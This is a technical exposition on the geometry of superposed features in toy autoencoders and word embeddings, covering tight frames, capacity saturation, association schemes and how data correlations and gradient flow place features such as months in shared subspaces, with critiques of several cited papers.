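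For a tight frame all the eigenvalues are equal, so the condition is only that the longest vector's squared length is at most the total squared length divided by the dimension. Squared lengths of 4, 1 and 1 in the plane break this limit, because 4 is greater than 6/2 = 3. The larger eigenvalue must be at least 4 and the two must add up to 6, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are 4 and 2. The long vector then lies alone on one line, and the two short ones lie on the perpendicular line. The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues also gives each of its most important features a line to itself.

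In a real network the lengths are not fixed, as training changes them along with the directions. Caine, Needham and Shonkwiler (2025), in *Optimization and the Topology of Spaces of Parseval Frames*, study a function in which lengths may vary at a cost:

‖F − I‖² + ¼ Σ_i (‖W_i‖²/r_i − 1)².

The first term is the sum of the squared entries of F − I, and r_i is the target for the squared length of vector i. Every stationary point again consists of tight frames in orthogonal subspaces, possibly with some zero vectors. But if the targets are rational and some tight frame with coefficient 1 meets them, the only local minima are tight frames of this kind, and descent with small steps from almost any starting matrix ends at one.

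The eigenvector property is thus common among stationary points of losses built from squared inner products. Separate clusters with different coefficients are harder to obtain, because they require either features of very unequal length or importance, or a loss that treats positive and negative overlaps differently.

### The 3,200 training runs

Ivanov and colleagues checked the saturation assumption in the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Their 3,200 runs used 1,024 equally important features and covered 32 hidden widths from 16 to 512 dimensions, 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, and two random seeds for each combination. The sum of the D_i was close to m in every run. The sums formed two peaks corresponding to different sparsity levels. The shortfall was largest when features were very sparse, though Ivanov and colleagues describe it only as slight. W kept its full rank throughout,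 so the missing capacity came from features spread over several eigenspaces rather than from unused dimensions.

A second test used all 3,276,800 features from these runs. If a cluster is localized at the eigenvalue λ, then D_i = ‖W_i‖²/λ, so plotting D_i against ‖W_i‖² gives a line through the origin with slope 1/λ. Ivanov and colleagues fitted a line to each cluster and recorded how good the fit was and how far the slope was from 1/λ. They compared both measures with the cluster's degree of localization, which is the average over the cluster of each feature's largest share in any eigenspace. Agreement with the predicted slope depended strongly on sparsity, with tighter clusters at low sparsity and more diffuse features at high sparsity.

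This test provides less evidence than its size suggests. The formula for D_i in terms of the mean eigenvalue holds for any matrix, trained or not. The slope is therefore close to 1/λ whenever the mean eigenvalues in a cluster are close to λ, even if the features are spread over many nearby eigenspaces. A line is also hard to fit when the features in a cluster all have about the same length, as expected for equally important features arranged in a regular shape.

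The result also depends on how Ivanov and colleagues sorted the features into clusters, which they do not describe. Coefficients that should be equal differ slightly in a trained network, so researchers have to decide which eigenvalues to pool, and a looser tolerance makes the features look more localized.

An appendix reports the same linear relation for features with unequal sparsities, but only in one sentence and with plots for 256 dimensions that have placeholder captions. This is not enough to show whether the theorem's assumption holds for those features.

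### What a nearly full total implies

Exact saturation guarantees at least one tight frame, but there may be only one. A single tight frame that contains every feature satisfies the theorem, even if it divides capacity among them unequally. At the other extreme, a network that represents m features in orthogonal directions and drops the rest also saturates the bound, without any superposition. This may be what happens in the runs with dense inputs.

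Nor is a total near the maximum always a sign of training. For n random unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared inner product of two different vectors averages 1/m. The denominator of D_i is then about 1 + (n − 1)/m, and the total is about

nm/(n + m − 1).

For 1,024 features, this gives the following baseline:

| Dimensions m | Features per dimension | Total for random vectors, as a share of m |
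|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 94.2% |
| 128 | 8 | 89.0% |
| 256 | 4 | 80.1% |
| 512 | 2 | 66.7% |

At 16 dimensions, a network with random initial weights is almost saturated before training begins, even though its features are not localized. By a standard result on random matrices, the eigenvalues of F lie roughly between 49 and 81, and a typical feature has about a sixteenth of its squared length along each of the 16 eigenvectors. The total is high only because the eigenvalues are all fairly close to their mean of 64. At 512 dimensions, a total close to m is far above the random value, so it is evidence that training arranged the features. The sweep is therefore most informative for the wide networks and provides little evidence about the narrow ones, where features far outnumber dimensions.

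Ivanov and colleagues also work out how much an almost saturated total constrains individual features. They define the slack of a feature as

σ_i = 1 − D_i/ℓ_i,

the fraction of its leverage that it loses by not being an eigenvector. Since the leverage scores add up to the rank, the shortfall is exactly

rank(W) − Σ D_i = Σ ℓ_iσ_i.

If the total is 2% below the rank, the right-hand side is 2% of the rank. Features with a slack of 0.2 or more lose at least a fifth of their leverage, so together they can have at most 0.02/0.2 = 10% of all leverage. In 512 dimensions, that is about 51 dimensions' worth. These could be more than 10% of the features, because many features with little leverage each could fit within the same limit.

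A small slack, in turn, limits how widely a feature can spread only when the eigenvalues are far apart. If all of a feature's eigenvalues lie between λ_min and λ_max, Ivanov and colleagues show that

σ_i ≤ ((λ_max − λ_min)/(λ_max + λ_min))².

By this bound, a feature can have a slack of 0.2 only if its largest eigenvalue is at least 2.6 times its smallest. The coefficients of small clusters are much closer together than that. For example, a feature divided between the eigenspaces of a triangle (3/2) and an opposite pair (2) has a slack of at most 1/49, or about 2%.

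Five vectors arranged like the ribs of an umbrella show how little this can be. Give each a height of √0.4 and a horizontal part of length √0.6, with the horizontal parts pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. All five have length 1, and their frame operator is

```
F =   3/2    0     0
       0    3/2    0
       0     0     2
```

the same as for rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. But the inner products between the ribs are about 0.59 for neighbours and −0.09 for the others. No two ribs are orthogonal, so the set does not divide into clusters at all. Each rib has 60% of its squared length in the horizontal plane and 40% on the vertical axis, which gives a mean eigenvalue of 1.7 and D_i = 0.588. The total is 2.94, or 98% of the maximum, compared with exactly 3 for the triangle and the pair.

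The individual values separate the two cases much more clearly than the totals do. The triangle's three features are at ⅔ and the pair's two are at ½, while all five ribs are at 0.588. For these small shapes, Elhage and colleagues' plots of D_i for every feature are therefore better evidence of separate subspaces than a total close to m.

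## Recognising the shape inside a subspace

Any tight set of five unit vectors in a plane has coefficient 5/2, whether or not it is a pentagon. For example, the set can be a triangle plus two unit vectors that are perpendicular to each other, at any angle to the triangle. The triangle contributes 3/2 times the identity matrix to F and the perpendicular pair contributes the identity, so F is 5/2 times the identity, as it is for a pentagon. Every feature also has D_i = ⅖ in both sets.

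There are many more such sets. Dykema and Strawn's *Manifold structure of spaces of spherical tight frames* calculates how many parameters can vary while n unit vectors in d dimensions stay tight. If n and d have no common factor, the number is (n − d − 1)(d − 1), not counting rotations of the whole set. This gives two parameters for five vectors in a plane and eight for eight vectors in three dimensions.

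Unit vectors in the plane are tight exactly when doubling their angles gives vectors that add up to zero. If there are five, the new vectors form a closed chain of five equal links when laid end to end. The chain has five angles, but closing it fixes two of them and a third only rotates the whole chain, which leaves two free.

The missing information is in the Gram matrix, M. Bodmann and Haas (2014), in *Frame potentials and the geometry of frames*, prove that two frames have the same Gram matrix exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. For a tight cluster, M is λ times a projector that acts on lists of feature values. Clusters with the same n and d therefore differ only in the d-dimensional subspace it projects onto. Symmetry reduces the possible subspaces from a continuous family to a small finite set.

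### Classes of pairs

A symmetry of a cluster is a reordering of its features that leaves M unchanged. In a regular shape, some symmetry carries any given feature to any other. Ivanov and colleagues sort the ordered pairs of features into classes, putting two pairs in the same class if a symmetry carries one to the other. All pairs in a class then have the same inner product. If A_r is the matrix with a 1 for each pair in class r and a 0 everywhere else, and c_r is the inner product for that class, then

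M = Σ c_r A_r.

The matrices A_r form an association scheme. *Independent sets in association schemes* defines this as a set of matrices of zeros and ones with four properties:

- one of them is the identity matrix I;
- they add up to J, the matrix of all ones;
- the transpose of each is also in the set;
- the product of any two is a weighted sum of matrices in the set.

The last property follows from the symmetry. The entry of A_rA_s for features i and j counts the features k for which (i, k) is in class r and (k, j) is in class s. A symmetry that carries (i, j) to another pair also carries each such k to a feature that meets the same conditions for the new pair, so the count is the same for every pair in a class.

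The weighted sums of the A_r form the Bose–Mesner algebra of the scheme. In the regular shapes discussed here, (i, j) and (j, i) always belong to the same class, so every matrix in the algebra is symmetric. If A and B are in the algebra, so is AB, which means AB = (AB)ᵀ = BA. Symmetric matrices that commute have common eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues call these eigenspaces strata, following Bailey's *Association schemes* (2004). Each matrix in the algebra multiplies all the lists in a stratum by the same number. There are as many strata as classes, counting the pairs of a feature with itself as a class.

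The regular simplex is the simplest case. Any reordering of its p features is a symmetry, so there are only two classes, with matrices I and J − I. One stratum contains the lists whose entries are all equal, and the other contains those whose entries sum to zero. If the inner product of two different features is c, then M = I + c(J − I) multiplies the first stratum by 1 + (p − 1)c and the second by 1 − c.

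In a tight cluster, the nonzero eigenvalues of M are all equal, so there are three possibilities. If c = 0, the features are orthogonal. If c = 1, they are p copies of one vector. If c = −1/(p − 1), they form a simplex, and M is zero on the first stratum and equals p/(p − 1) times the projector that removes the average. Iverson, Jasper and Mixon (2017) point out in *Optimal line packings from finite group actions* that the algebra of every association scheme contains the Gram matrices of these three arrangements, up to scaling.

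### The pentagon

Number the features of a pentagon from 0 to 4, with feature k at an angle of 72k degrees. The pentagon has ten symmetries, five rotations and five reflections, and they sort the pairs into three classes. A feature can be paired with itself, with one of its two neighbours, or with one of the two features further away. Let A₁ be the matrix for neighbours and A₂ the matrix for the more distant pairs. The inner products are cos 72° and cos 144°, so

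M = I + 0.309A₁ − 0.809A₂.

One can check the product rule by counting two-step walks, where each step goes from a feature to one of its neighbours. From any feature, two walks return to the start and one leads to each of the two more distant features, so A₁² = 2I + A₂.

There are three strata. The first contains the constant lists. The second contains the combinations of cos(72°k) and sin(72°k), which complete one cycle as k goes once around the pentagon. The third contains the combinations of cos(144°k) and sin(144°k), which complete two cycles.

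| Stratum | Dimension | A₁ | A₂ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 0.618 − 1.618 = 0 |
| One cycle | 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 5/2 |
| Two cycles | 2 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

M is therefore 5/2 times the projector onto the one-cycle stratum.

The same strata give every other tight cluster with these symmetries. Iverson and colleagues show that when the class matrices commute, each projector in the algebra is a sum of stratum projectors. Three strata allow seven nonempty choices:

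| Strata where M is not zero | Dimensions | λ | Cluster of five unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 5 | Five copies of one vector |
| One cycle, or two cycles | 2 | 5/2 | Pentagon |
| Constant and either of the others | 3 | 5/3 | Ribs of an umbrella |
| One cycle and two cycles | 4 | 5/4 | Simplex |
| All three | 5 | 1 | Orthogonal vectors |

The two-cycle stratum also gives a pentagon, but the features go round it in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, so features that are neighbours in the other pentagon are two places apart in this one. So if a cluster is known to have these symmetries, its coefficient determines its shape, though not always the order of its features. The triangle with two extra vectors is missing from the table because it lacks these symmetries.

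### The identification theorem

In the main text of *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov and colleagues state the theorem that a tight cluster is an instance of an association scheme if and only if the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix "coincide" with the strata.

The pentagon contradicts this wording. It has three strata, but its M has only two eigenspaces, because the constant and two-cycle strata both have eigenvalue 0 and together form one three-dimensional eigenspace. In any tight cluster, M has at most two eigenspaces. Taken literally, the theorem would therefore cover only schemes with two strata, and we could use it to recognise only simplices and copies of a single vector.

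The appendix version has "aligns" instead of "coincide", and its proof uses the right condition, that M multiplies each stratum by a single number. Each stratum must lie inside one eigenspace, but an eigenspace may contain several strata. For a tight cluster, M is therefore λ times a sum of stratum projectors, which agrees with the result of Iverson and colleagues.

Even with this correction, the theorem can only be used to compare a cluster with a given scheme. To apply it to a trained network, one would have to guess the scheme and match the features to its points. A simple check rules out many clusters in advance. Every row of a class matrix contains the same number of ones, so every row of M must contain the same inner products, each the same number of times. The triangle with two perpendicular vectors fails this check because the rows for the two added vectors contain a zero, but at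 least two of the triangle's three rows don't, whatever the angle.

Other tight clusters are much more regular but still fit no association scheme. *Dual near-factorizations and Schur products in association schemes* (Miraftab and Suda, 2026) constructs 15 vectors that form a spherical 3-design, which means that any polynomial of degree up to three has the same average over the 15 points as over the whole sphere. Every spherical 3-design is tight, but the Gram matrix of this one belongs to no symmetric Bose–Mesner algebra.

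Ivanov and colleagues present the theorem as a way to classify the shapes in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, but their experiments measured capacity and localization and did not sort trained clusters into schemes. The theorem covers the ideal simplices, polygons and antiprisms. Inner products in a trained network are never exactly equal, so sorting them into classes would again require a tolerance.

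### The cube and the square antiprism

Ivanov and colleagues note that a cube and a square antiprism both have eight vectors in three dimensions, so D_i = ⅜ cannot distinguish them. To compare the two, put four unit vectors at height h and four at height −h, each at distance r from the vertical axis and each four forming a square. Turning a square about the axis does not change its contribution to F, so F always has the eigenvalues given earlier for the antiprism, 4r² = 4(1 − h²) for horizontal directions and 8h² for the vertical one. With h² = 1/3 and r² = 2/3, F is (8/3)I. If the squares are aligned, the vectors form a cube, and turning one square by 45° produces the tight antiprism. F and all the D_i stay the same during the turn, while the inner products change:

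| Shape | Inner products of one vector with the other seven |
|---|---|
| Cube | ⅓ (three times), −⅓ (three times), −1 (once) |
| Tight antiprism | ⅓ (twice), 0.14 (twice), −⅓ (once), −0.80 (twice) |

The squared overlaps in each row add up to 5/3. But with zero biases and one active feature, the toy network's ReLU removes the negative overlaps, so only the positive ones add to the loss. The squares of the positive overlaps add up to 0.33 for the cube and 0.26 for the antiprism. This fits with Elhage and colleagues' finding that their networks formed antiprisms rather than cubes.

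The two shapes also belong to different schemes. The cube has four classes of pairs and strata of dimension 1, 3, 3 and 1, and M has eigenvalue 8/3 on one of the three-dimensional strata. The antiprism has five classes and strata of dimension 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and its M is nonzero on two of them. The eigenvalue is 4r² on a two-dimensional stratum, which corresponds to the horizontal plane in activation space, and 8h² on a one-dimensional stratum, which corresponds to the vertical axis.

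The antiprism can therefore become taller or flatter without losing symmetry, but it is tight only when h² = 1/3. At any other height, each feature is divided between two eigenspaces. A cube loses some of its symmetry if its height alone changes. Bodmann and Haas note that a set of vectors is tight if a group of rotations and reflections carries them into one another and the group is irreducible, meaning that no smaller nonzero subspace maps to itself under the whole group. The cube's symmetry group is irreducible, but the antiprism's is not, because all of its symmetries preserve the vertical axis.

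The loss need not favour the tight height either. For antiprisms of unit vectors with zero biases, the interference that one active feature causes is

2h⁴ + 2((1 − h²)/√2 − h²)².

The loss is lowest at h² ≈ 0.308, slightly below 1/3. It is 0.255 there, compared with 0.260 for the tight antiprism, and the eigenvalues of F are 2.77 and 2.47. The D_i add up to 2.99, so it would be hard to tell from the sum that the shape is not tight. A real network also adjusts its biases and the lengths of its vectors, which may move the best height in either direction.

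Ivanov and colleagues state their theorem only for features that each lie in one eigenspace, so it does not apply to such an antiprism. Their proof does not need this restriction. Without it, M still multiplies each stratum by a single number, so the comparison with a scheme also works for symmetric clusters that are not tight.

### Reversed vectors

For d + 1 vectors in d dimensions, Dykema and Strawn's formula gives zero free parameters, so a tight set cannot deform. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that d + 1 features in d dimensions must form a simplex if they are tight. This overlooks the signs of the vectors. Reversing the rock vector in the triangle leaves F at 3/2 times the identity, as noted earlier, but M changes:

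```
triangle                  rock reversed

  1   -1/2  -1/2           1    1/2   1/2
-1/2    1   -1/2          1/2    1   -1/2
-1/2  -1/2    1           1/2  -1/2    1
```

Both matrices have the same eigenvalues, but the list with eigenvalue 0 changes from (1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1). M no longer sends constant lists to zero, so it is not a multiple of the projector that removes the average. Its rows also no longer all contain the same set of inner products, so it doesn't belong to any association scheme.

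Goyal, Kovačević and Kelner proved that all tight sets of d + 1 unit vectors in d dimensions are the same up to rotations, reflections and the reversal of some vectors, and Dykema and Strawn later gave a new proof. If the features are labelled, there are exactly 2^d possible Gram matrices. For three vectors in a plane there are four, one for the triangle and three with one vector reversed. *k-Homogeneous Equiangular Tight Frames* (2025) uses the name "regular simplex" only when all the inner products are negative.

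Ivanov and colleagues' formal corollary about simplices is correct because it requires M to vanish on the constant lists. One can check this condition by adding up the feature vectors. Their sum is zero for the triangle but has length 2 after the reversal.

How much the signs matter depends on the decoder. In the toy network with zero biases, there are three inputs in which one feature has value 1 and the others are absent. Across these inputs, the squared errors from interference add up to 0 for the triangle and 1 after rock is reversed, so training should strongly favour the triangle. With a linear decoder and features that can be positive or negative, reversing both W_i and the sign of x_i leaves the activation unchanged, so the sign is only a convention.

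Shape measures that use absolute inner products also miss reversals. One of Bodmann and Haas's examples is a fan of N unit vectors in the plane, spaced 180°/N apart. This arrangement minimises the largest absolute inner product between any two of the vectors. With N = 5, the vectors are 36° apart, and reversing the second and fourth gives a pentagon without changing any of the absolute inner products. But neighbours in the fan have an inner product of 0.81, while the largest inner product between two vectors in the pentagon is 0.31.

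### Clustering candidate planes

Pfeifle's method clusters the projectors of small sets of features, without using coefficients or symmetries. It adapts the Hough transform, an image-processing technique for finding lines that pass through many points. Pfeifle treats the entries of each projector as the coordinates of a point, so the distance between two points measures how different their subspaces are. DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points, then finds subspaces that occur repeatedly.

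When six features form two triangles in orthogonal planes, the method can find both planes. The triangles have equal coefficients, so F has a single four-dimensional eigenspace, which does not identify the two planes. Of the 15 pairs of features, the three within each triangle share a projector, while the nine mixed pairs span nine different planes. The projectors therefore form two clusters of three, one for each triangle's plane, and nine isolated points.

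In the rock-paper-scissors example, the method also finds planes that are not clusters of features. Rock and heads span the same plane as rock and tails, because heads and tails lie on one line, and the same is true if paper or scissors replaces rock. Repetition alone is not enough to identify a cluster, so Pfeifle's program discards groups with one member and what Pfeifle calls pyramid clusters.

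Pfeifle attributes the program's instability under noise to the way it represents each plane. The program first reduces the vectors to a standard form that depends on which entries are zero. When noise replaces a zero with a tiny number, the standard form can change abruptly, so that two nearly identical planes get representations that are far apart.

This problem seems to lie more in the implementation than in the idea. If the columns of A are any basis of a plane, the formula A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ gives the same projector, so the basis doesn't need to be put in a standard form first. A little noise changes the projector only slightly, unless the columns of A are nearly parallel. Nearly parallel pairs would need separate treatment, as would opposite pairs like heads and tails, which span only a line.

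The number of candidates also makes shapes harder to find. The 400 features in one of Elhage and colleagues' networks form 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million triples. Pfeifle also tried topological data analysis, which studies the holes in a set of points at different scales, but concluded that it was probably not a good fit.

Finding a plane also does not identify the shape inside it. Five features in a plane could form a pentagon, or a triangle with two perpendicular vectors. In either arrangement, each of the ten pairs of features spans the same plane, as long as no two vectors are parallel.

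## How data correlations and training put features in a shared subspace

Most of the features in Elhage and colleagues' small networks were independent, but words in real text are correlated. "December" often appears near "Christmas", and "January" appears with "February" more often than with "August". Such correlations can cause a network to represent a whole group of features in a few dimensions, and the equations of gradient descent describe how the feature vectors move into those dimensions during training.

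### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on text from Wikipedia. They discarded very common words, such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training inputs covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word occurs in them and 0 otherwise. The network compresses these 10,000 entries into m hidden values and is trained to reconstruct the entries from those values. The features are still known in advance, which is the main advantage of the toy experiments, but their correlations come from real text.

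Without the ReLU, the best possible M = WᵀW is the projector onto the m principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary most. Suppose the inputs, with their averages subtracted, vary only along those directions. Then Mx = x, and the interference on feature i is

Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i.

The vector W_i has length less than 1, so feature i contributes only part of its own readout, and interference from other features contributes exactly the rest. In the simplest case, two features always take the same value. Both can be represented in one dimension by the vector 1/√2, so that each readout gets half its value from its own feature and half from the other.

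This solution also needs smaller weights. A network that uses the ReLU to remove interference needs feature vectors of length about 1, so their total squared length is roughly the number of represented features. For the projector, the total is only m, the number of hidden units. With 1,000 hidden units, that is 1,000 instead of up to 10,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours helpful interference, as does a narrow hidden layer.

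In this linear solution, the correlations between words appear only in M, not in the frame operator F. When M is a projector of rank m, all its nonzero eigenvalues are 1, so F is the identity matrix whatever the data. The features form a single tight frame and saturate capacity.

To see when a network with a ReLU adopts this solution, Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, in which neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, since six dimensions are just enough for six pairs. With twelve, it gave every feature its own dimension.

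With 200 hidden units, the network trained on Wikipedia placed related words in visible groups, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The words were grouped by similarity, not separated into orthogonal subspaces. Prieto and colleagues found the groups with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. The groups faded at 800 units but reappeared when training included weight decay. Even words that the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, landed among related words, so a word's position there doesn't show that the network represents it accurately.

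In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the month features, although no two months were orthogonal. The vectors for seasonal words pointed towards those of the months they occur with, so "December" added to the readout of "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to the readout of "Christmas" nearly cancel.

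When "Christmas" was the only active word, its output was 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation passages that contained it, the other words brought the output closer to 1. "Beatles" depended even more on context. Its output was near zero when it was the only active word, yet the network explained more than half of its variance across real passages. Interference from other words can thus help reconstruct "Beatles", and a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive when a passage is about the band but does not contain the word.

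The dominant mechanism varies from word to word. In a network with 800 hidden units, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. As the hidden layer widened, the months became orthogonal, but the first ten Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement. Prieto and colleagues have no general rule for when each mechanism dominates. They found the same kinds of groups and circles in a second collection of web text and in a small transformer.

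The months' plane is a shared subspace, but it is not a cluster in the strict sense, which requires it to be orthogonal to all other features. The features for "Christmas" and "summer" also have components in the plane.

### Circles without correlations

Circles can also form when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add integers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of integers or cities occurred only once, so the data contained no correlations between them. The learned vectors for the integers still formed circles, and those for the cities formed a map.

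In these networks, the dimensions of the plane represent quantities that the task requires, such as the sine and cosine of an angle or the coordinates of a city. Prieto and colleagues call them value-coding features. When they kept only these dimensions and replaced the others, over 90% of the total, with their averages, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on addition and from 98% to 93% on the map task. Removing the value-coding dimensions instead reduced accuracy to 3% on addition and 22% on the map task.

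The projector model depends on what counts as a feature. If each of the 113 integers is a feature with a unit vector on the circle, the plane has coefficient 113/2 and looks extremely crowded. If the features are instead the sine and cosine, the plane holds two orthogonal features and has no superposition.

### From a cycle to a plane

A short calculation with the days of the week shows how cyclic correlations lead to a plane. Number the days from 0 to 6, and suppose that the similarity of two days depends only on the number of steps between them, going the shorter way around the week. Let it be 1 for a day and itself, and ½, ¼ and ⅛ for days one, two and three steps apart. The similarity matrix K begins

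```
 1   1/2  1/4  1/8  1/8  1/4  1/2
1/2   1   1/2  1/4  1/8  1/8  1/4
1/4  1/2   1   1/2  1/4  1/8  1/8
```

and each further row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

Now multiply K by a wave, the list whose entry for day k is cos(θk), where θ = 2πn/7 and n is the number of cycles per week. Write s_d for the similarity at distance d. The two days at distance d from day k together contribute

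s_d [cos(θ(k − d)) + cos(θ(k + d))] = 2 s_d cos(θd) cos(θk).

Every contribution is a multiple of cos(θk), so the result is the same wave, multiplied by

μ_n = s₀ + 2s₁ cos θ + 2s₂ cos 2θ + 2s₃ cos 3θ.

The same holds for sin(θk). Sine and cosine waves are therefore eigenvectors of K for any choice of the four similarities, which affect only the eigenvalues:

| Cycles per week | Dimensions | Eigenvalue of K |
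|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.36 |

The constant list with no cycles represents what all days have in common, and subtracting the average vector removes it. The leading pair of waves is then the one with a single cycle. Keeping only this pair and scaling the vectors to length 1 gives

W_k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

so the days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon. Over the seven days, the squared cosines add up to 7/2, the squared sines also add up to 7/2, and the products of sine and cosine add up to zero. Hence F = (7/2)P, where P projects onto the plane of the heptagon, and each day has D_i = 2/7.

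If the inner products are meant to approximate K itself, the vectors are shorter, and the coefficient is 1.29, the eigenvalue of K.

Adding the two-cycle waves gives a closer approximation in four dimensions, with

F = 1.29 P₁ + 0.48 P₂.

Each day now has 73% of its squared length in one plane and 27% in the other. The D_i add up to 3.32 instead of 4, even though the arrangement is symmetric. Cyclic data therefore lead to orthogonal planes but do not confine each feature to a single plane, which the theorem on capacity saturation requires.

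### Deriving the geometry of months and places from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply this argument to word embeddings, models such as word2vec that learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. If P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i is how often word i occurs, the relevant matrix is

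K_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)).

Each entry of K lies between −2 and 2, and is 0 if the two words co-occur as often as chance predicts. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training approximately minimises the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − K. The embeddings therefore keep the leading eigenvectors of K.

The central assumption is that co-occurrence depends only on distance along some underlying scale, once one allows for how common each word is. For months, the scale is a circle, K is circulant, and the principal components of the embeddings are sine and cosine waves. Karkada and colleagues also derive how strong each wave is when co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance. With many evenly spaced words on the circle, the wave with n cycles has an amplitude proportional to

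√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls. Slow waves are the strongest, so the first two components show a circle. The next component bends it into the saddle shape of a Pringle crisp.

Years lie on a scale with two ends, so their waves do not complete whole cycles and the curve stays open. Places lie on a two-dimensional scale. The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a year from a few components. The probe's squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components.

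Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence matrix for months was nearly circulant and fitted the exponential rule well except on the diagonal, which matters little because adding the same number to every diagonal entry does not change the eigenvectors. Years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually often. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model based only on distances reproduced the leading components' slow variation across the map. The same patterns appeared in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

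The theory correctly predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative strengths, but usually not their absolute size. The derivation is simplest if K has no negative eigenvalues. The real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but a weaker assumption covers this case.

The circle does not depend on how often the months co-occur with each other. When Karkada and colleagues set all co-occurrences between months to the level expected by chance, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They left "May" out of the principal component analysis because of its other meaning. Words such as "ski" and "beach" have the same seasonal pattern, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

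The explanation relies on the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far a perturbation can rotate an eigenspace. If N words vary with the seasons, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months changes the matrix by a fixed amount, so it barely rotates the eigenspaces when N is large. As in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, seasonal words in general share the plane, not just the twelve months.

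Karkada and colleagues also derive orthogonal subspaces for different properties. In their model, each word has a season and several yes-or-no attributes, such as being plural. Season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so their effects multiply. K is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_iP_j), so these effects add in K. The seasonal waves and the attributes are then mutually orthogonal eigenvectors of K, and each gets its own dimensions in the embedding.

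The model uses no ReLU or penalty on interference. But its vocabulary contains a word for every combination of season and attributes, which no real language does. The subspaces also separate properties of words rather than groups of words, since a single word vector can have both a seasonal part and a plural part.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries. On a smaller collection of 17 million words, they found that the distance between months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The predicted and actual positions of the months in the first four components had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. They then studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. These chords have two approximate symmetries: moving every chord up by the same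 interval, and exchanging major with minor by inversion. The theory predicts that the major and minor chords form two interleaved circles in the same plane, and the chords' actual positions matched the prediction with a cosine of 0.98.

For stars and other objects in the sky, the symmetry is rotation of a sphere, and the predicted subspaces have three, five and seven dimensions. The average cosine in this case was only 0.55, based on four astronomy books with 131,000 words in total.

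Word embeddings and autoencoders should represent the months differently when they have many dimensions. Extra dimensions let an embedding match K more closely, so neighbouring months stay similar, as they are in K. An autoencoder with enough dimensions makes the months orthogonal, because it has to reproduce each month separately. Whether the months form a circle therefore depends on the training objective as well as on the statistics of the text.

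### How gradient descent moves the eigenspaces

The derivations from word counts describe where training ends. Ivanov and colleagues also derive how the Gram matrix changes along the way. They use gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which dW/dt = −∇_W L. In the toy autoencoder, the loss L depends on the weights only through M and the biases. Let G be the matrix of derivatives ∂L/∂M_ij, and let Φ = G + Gᵀ. A small change dW changes M by dWᵀW + WᵀdW, and therefore changes the loss by

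dL = Σ_{i,j} G_ij dM_ij = tr((WΦ)ᵀ dW).

The gradient with respect to W is thus WΦ, which gives dW/dt = −WΦ. Since M = WᵀW and Φ is symmetric,

dM/dt = (dW/dt)ᵀW + Wᵀ(dW/dt) = −(MΦ + ΦM).

(Ivanov and colleagues define Φ in one place as half of G + Gᵀ, but their derivation uses the full sum, as this equation requires.)

For a single feature, the flow is dW_i/dt = −Σ_j Φ_ji W_j. A negative Φ_ij pulls W_i towards W_j, and a positive one pushes it away. With the loss scaled by ½, the toy autoencoder has

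Φ_ij = −E[δ_i x_j + x_i δ_j],

where E is the average over inputs and δ_i is the error x_i − x'_i times the importance of feature i, or zero if the ReLU has set output i to zero. If output i tends to be too low when feature j is present, the two vectors move together. If it is too high, they move apart. If the ReLU has already silenced the output, it exerts no force.

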